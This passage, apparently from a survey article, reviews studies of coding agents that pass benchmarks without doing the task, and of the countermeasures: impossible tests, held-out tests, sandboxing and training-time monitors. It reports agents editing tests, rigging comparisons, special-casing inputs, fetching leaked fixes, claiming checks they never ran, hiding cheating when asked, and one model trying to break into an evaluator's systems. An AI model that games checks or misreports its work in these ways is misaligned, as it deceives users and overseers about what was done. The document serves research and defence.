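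The researchers treat this as a failure of self-checking, although the record of the run doesn't show whether the model understood that its comparison had become meaningless. Either way, telling the agent to check again didn't help. On 54 of the 63 tasks, openJiuwen asked the model to re-check every requirement before it finished. These requests led to more testing, but they didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs the researchers compared. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the faulty comparison and again reported an exact match. A user who wants a useful second check needs to supply a criterion the agent can't redefine, such as a sample picture with a fixed frame number.

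## How agents pass without doing the task, and what prevents it

The agent that designed the console chip reported a perfect match because it had changed its own comparison. An agent that can access the official tests can also edit them, store the expected answers, or copy a published solution. These exploits undermine different steps in the inference from passing the check to having done the task, so a measure that stops one may not stop another.

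### Five ways to pass

| What the agent does | What the pass no longer shows |
|---|---|
| Satisfies a weak specification | That work meeting the specification meets the goal |
| Fits its work to the visible tests | That work passing the tests meets the specification |
| Alters the check or its result | That the intended check ran on the delivered work |
| Fetches an existing solution | That the agent can solve such tasks itself |
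| Claims work it hasn't done | That anyone did the work or checked it |

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an earlier case similar to the vericoding benchmark's empty-list program. GenProg, a system that repairs programs by trying many small changes, had to sort a list. It returned an empty list because the check tested only whether the output was in order. A model can also learn to exploit a weak specification during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team scored web pages with a judge that saw only the source code and screenshots. The model they were training learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser didn't have this problem.

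An agent fits its work to the visible tests when its program handles the tested inputs but not the general problem. The crudest form is a lookup table, and a subtler one is a heuristic that solves small cases properly but returns 0 for every large one, because 0 is often right.

An agent can alter the check by weakening or deleting tests, changing the settings that decide which tests run, or returning an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with.

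An agent that fetches or remembers a solution may submit a correct fix, but passing this way doesn't show how it would do on a bug nobody has fixed yet.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed work it hadn't done. The agent opened a web page that returned only one introductory sentence. It then stated a fact that wasn't in that sentence, added that the article "states it directly", and reported that it had verified everything. The benchmark gave it full credit.

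### Tests that no honest solution can pass

On an ordinary task, a shortcut and a real solution both pass, so researchers have to read the agent's work to tell them apart. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the instructions. For the sorting task, one version might change an expected answer so that [3, 1, 2] must return [1, 2, 4]. Another would keep the correct test and add the wrong one, so that the same call must return two different results. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written description where it conflicts with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A correct program fails, so any agent that passes has broken the instructions.

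Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model wrote the alterations, and for SWE-bench the researchers discarded any altered task that the original human fix or an unchanged program could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. After each unsuccessful submission, they learned which tests had failed.

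GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong answer. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used rigged comparisons, special cases for the tested inputs, and functions that counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer accordingly. The models cheated more when the original task was easier, perhaps because an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut through it.

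These rates count violations, not all of which are false passes. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of them the agent corrected a wrong test, which a user might well want despite the instruction. An agent that does this may also have written a correct program, but its pass is no evidence of that, because the agent chose what the test would accept.

The models above are all from 2025. Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible tasks, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking rate on coding problems was 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding an instruction against hacking lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0%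 to 31.6%. An instruction that reduces hacking for one model on one kind of task therefore may not reduce it for another model or task.

### Instructions, permission to stop and access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions, and ran the same models on the original, solvable tasks to see what each measure cost.

| Measure | Effect on impossible tasks | Cost on solvable tasks |
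|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | On contest problems, GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant difference |
| Permission to stop and report an error in the task | On SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Slightly fewer passes |
| Tests the agent can read but not change | Large drop for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Little |
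| Tests the agent can't see | Almost no passes for any model | Noticeably fewer passes |

The wording of the instructions affects how often agents cheat, in ways that are hard to predict. The two looser versions both prohibited changes to the tests, and one also asked the agent to pass all tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems with either version. The strictest version told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the error, and not write code to fit the faulty test. This reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench than on the contest problems, lowering GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench only from 66% to 54%.

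Permission to stop lets the agent end a task without passing or failing. Without it, the agent had to keep working after every failed submission, and repeated failure seems to encourage cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on solvable tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. When an agent reports a real conflict, the user learns that the check is faulty. The drawback is that the agent may stop on a task it could have solved.

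Zhong and colleagues made tests read-only by restoring the original files before scoring, so edits to them had no effect. An agent can still store the answers or rig a comparison in its own code. And if a test is wrong, a correct program fails and the agent can't fix the test, so read-only tests work best when the agent is also allowed to report faulty ones.

Hidden tests keep agents from seeing the expected answers, but they often also hide details that a correct solution needs. In the SWE-bench task with the function name `get_annotation`, a hidden test can reject good work because the task doesn't disclose that name. Agents may also be more likely to exploit scoring when they can see how it works. Luo and colleagues cite a METR comparison in which o3 hacked 30.4% of its attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, and they name the first benchmark's visible scoring function as one possible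 reason.

### Keeping some of the tests back

One compromise is to give the agent most of the tests, hold back the rest, and judge it on both sets. Gabor and colleagues did this with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent, which could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them. They first tried three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

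Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these nine, Codex stored test answers in its program four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. On the other 145 problems, Codex did this once, Claude Code three times and Gemini never. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the gap suggests that rejecting right answers pushes agents into cheating. Fixing an over-strict test can therefore prevent false passes too.

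The Qwen team screens its training tasks for this reason. It found one task whose entire description was "do-while loop", although the tests also required two unrelated operators. In another, the tests required an output message that contained the original programmer's spelling mistake.

Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one that the researchers had held out. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. Treating every held-out failure as cheating would wrongly flag the four honest attempts. But if the tests are used to check the work, it was correct to fail the solution that missed a special case, and failing the slow ones was a mistake only if the user doesn't care about speed.

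Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so inputs missing from one group tended to be missing from the other. Also, even if ten tests are a random sample of real inputs, passing all ten shows only, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on less than 26% of real inputs.

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to read the final programs. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case of misbehaviour and raised one false alarm. These figures may leave out cases that every method missed, because people reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest. Longer tasks are harder to judge. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, two Claude models that read the full record of each attempt detected 86% to 89% of the cheating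 on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, an agent had to replace an outdated setting name. It instead made the program prefer the old name, as the faulty test required, and called this "backward compatibility".

When Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no clear overall trend in hacking over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less with each generation. Newer models also solve more of these problems honestly, so there is less need to cheat on them, and the models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

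### Exploitation or weak grading

Artificial tasks make cheating easy to recognise but don't show how much it affects published scores. Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI therefore examined 3,810 passing attempts on five existing benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent didn't solve the intended task in an acceptable way. They counted an unearned pass as exploitation only when they had evidence of a concrete method for getting round the check, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection between the method and the grade.

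For example, one agent knew the first six characters of the right answer and used an arbitrary constant to produce a result that began with them. Luo and colleagues counted this as exploitation. Another agent had to add seven tests to an existing file but put them in a new one, and it passed because the grader didn't detect this. That pass was also unearned, but the fault was in the grader.

One language model made each of these judgements, a second challenged it, and a third settled disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models' final label matched theirs on all 31. The eight disagreements show that even people find it hard to tell exploitation from weak grading.

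The rates were highest on SWE-bench Pro. Each percentage below is a share of the tasks that the model passed, limited where possible to tasks that the same company's other models also passed.

| Model | Tasks | Exploitation | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
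| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

Agents mostly exploited the tasks by finding the official fix in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the models' honesty. The runs came from different setups, and some agents may have had access to the history or the internet when others didn't. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, which gave it more chances to be caught.

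A model's intent matters more for deciding what to repair than for interpreting its score. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that an unintended solution undermines a measurement whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. On that view, the last two columns should be counted together, and 30% of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes were unearned even though the model rarely exploited anything.

Exploits can change which model looks better in a comparison. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so the newer model has the lower pass rate. But Fable 5 exploited the benchmark on 39 of its tasks and Fable 5.1 on four, which leaves 13 earned passes for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. Even these counts don't show which model is better at programming, since Fable 5 might have solved some of the 39 tasks honestly if it hadn't found the answers.

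### Removing leaked answers

Benchmarks built from old public bugs are easy to exploit because the fixes are already online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company Cursor measured this on SWE-bench Pro, using a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without showing it which had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web.

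Cursor then removed the project history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked all network access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. The pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. It fell by less than one percentage point for the older Opus 4.6.

Without the restrictions, Opus 4.8 both retrieved the fix and passed in about 55% of all its attempts, but its pass rate fell by only 14 points under them. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself, so retrieving an answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it. Some of the drop may also come from blocking legitimate work, because an agent without internet access can't read online documentation. If users will give the agent internet access, the restricted score may understate how often it would deliver a working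 fix.

Blocking every route to an answer is harder than blocking the known ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that hides the history elsewhere on the same machine and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive.

Luo and colleagues ran into both problems when they repaired three tasks. In one, agents had to reconstruct the digital description of an industrial robot, and three models had downloaded an existing description from different places. Blocking the addresses they had used would have left others open, so the researchers cut off all network access. In nine new attempts, no agent reached the existing description, and one solved the task honestly.

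In another task, an early repair blocked the route an agent had used to reach the answer, and replaying the recorded exploit failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test was still on the machine, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers deleted the copy, none of four more attempts reached the answer, and one passed honestly. New attempts therefore test a repair better than a replay does, because a new agent can look for other routes. They also show whether an honest agent can still pass. However, a few attempts can't rule out a route that none of them tried.

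### What agents admit afterwards

Agents don't always report their shortcuts when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching online for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't a target. When AISI later asked the models about suspicious or prohibited actions, they didn't reliably mention these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to believe that the action was allowed.

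The models' written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either. They often took a prohibited step without mentioning it, and sometimes they considered whether the step would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI used a language model to read the full record of actions and had people review the transcripts behind its published results.

A second agent that checks the work can have the same fault. The Qwen team found that agents evaluating large programs often judged the code by reading it, without running anything. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it, and others explained away failed tests. Instructions that addressed these habits raised the share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best of several programs from 57.9% to 67.4%. But an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

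### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team also studied how shortcuts affect training. It trained its model, Qwen-Turbo, to fix bugs in real projects and rewarded it when its change passed the tests. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to check the agent's attempts for seven behaviours. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed.

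| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing changes according to how the grader might work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test software or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
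| Altering tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the attempts that looked for the fix outside the project passed more often than average. The team concludes that its earlier precautions had removed much of the advantage of the other shortcuts. The figures don't prove this, because agents may turn to shortcuts on hard tasks, which have low pass rates anyway. A behaviour with a low pass rate can also affect more of the passing results. Multiplying the two columns shows that about a quarter of all passing attempts involved fitting code to visible tests, while only about 5% involved retrieving the fix. Some of the flagged behaviour is also fairly innocent, such as one agent adding a test file to reproduce a bug.

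The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The monitor examined the commands, network requests and edited files in each attempt. At intervals, a reviewing agent read new attempts and added any recurring shortcuts to the list the monitor used. The team calls a pass *clean* if it didn't trigger the monitor. Without the penalty, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes came from shortcuts, and the rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training. This drop didn't occur with the penalty.

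The final results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The penalty lowered the overall pass rate by 7.7 points but raised the rate of clean passes by 20.3 points. If the monitor's verdicts are right, a developer who looked only at the bottom row would have chosen the wrong model.

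The assumption matters because the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts in training and to decide which passes were "clean". A model can avoid the penalty by solving more tasks honestly or by using shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, and both would increase the number of clean passes. If the monitor missed no shortcuts in the model trained without the penalty, about a third of the penalised model's clean passes would have to be undetected shortcuts to account for the whole gain. That seems a lot, but the published results don't rule it out. A better test would run both models in an environment like Cursor's, where they can't fetch the answers, and have a separate auditor look for other shortcuts. A clean pass can also be an honest but incorrect solution that the tests don't catch.

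### Whether every fixed check wears out

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". People can't state everything they want in advance, and often notice an omission only when they see a bad result. Training then rewards the agent for finding whatever they left out. The team therefore thinks developers must keep improving their checks as their agents improve.

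SWE-bench Pro fits this description, because its answers were always in the project history but did little harm until models became good at finding them. Luo and colleagues also cite BenchJack, an automated attacker that scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks.

The team's conclusion doesn't hold in every case, though. If a check is sound and its assumptions hold, no agent, however capable, can get a wrong result past it. For example, if an agent has to submit the three coefficients of a quadratic polynomial, testing the polynomial at three different points exposes every wrong answer. Freivalds's random test keeps the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product within the same small limit, whoever computed the product.

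Neither of the two theorems the team cites refutes this. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides correctly about every program, but a proof checker can reject every program that comes without a valid proof. The unhackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that training can raise the pass rate while the agent achieves the goal less often, even with a sound check. That is a good reason not to use such a check as the only reward, but it doesn't make any of the passes false.

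A more capable agent can still defeat a sound check by making the check's assumptions false. A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A designer who assumes that the agent can't reach the grader has to re-examine that assumption for each more capable agent, even if the check doesn't change.

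Nobody has a sound check for ordinary code and ordinary tests, and in that case the Qwen team's advice is right. Newer models don't necessarily exploit such tests more than older ones. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and exploitation rates on SWE-bench Pro fell with the newest models that Luo and colleagues examined. But a designer who relies on the agent's restraint has no guarantee, because the next model may behave differently.

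Designers can look for weaknesses in their checks before an agent does. Luo and colleagues describe a method in which one agent attacks a benchmark's checks, another repairs them, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. The third agent is essential because a check that rejected everything would also stop every attack. From the task description alone, the attacker could exploit 16% of the 1,968 tasks audited across five benchmarks. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the repairs reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to 0%.
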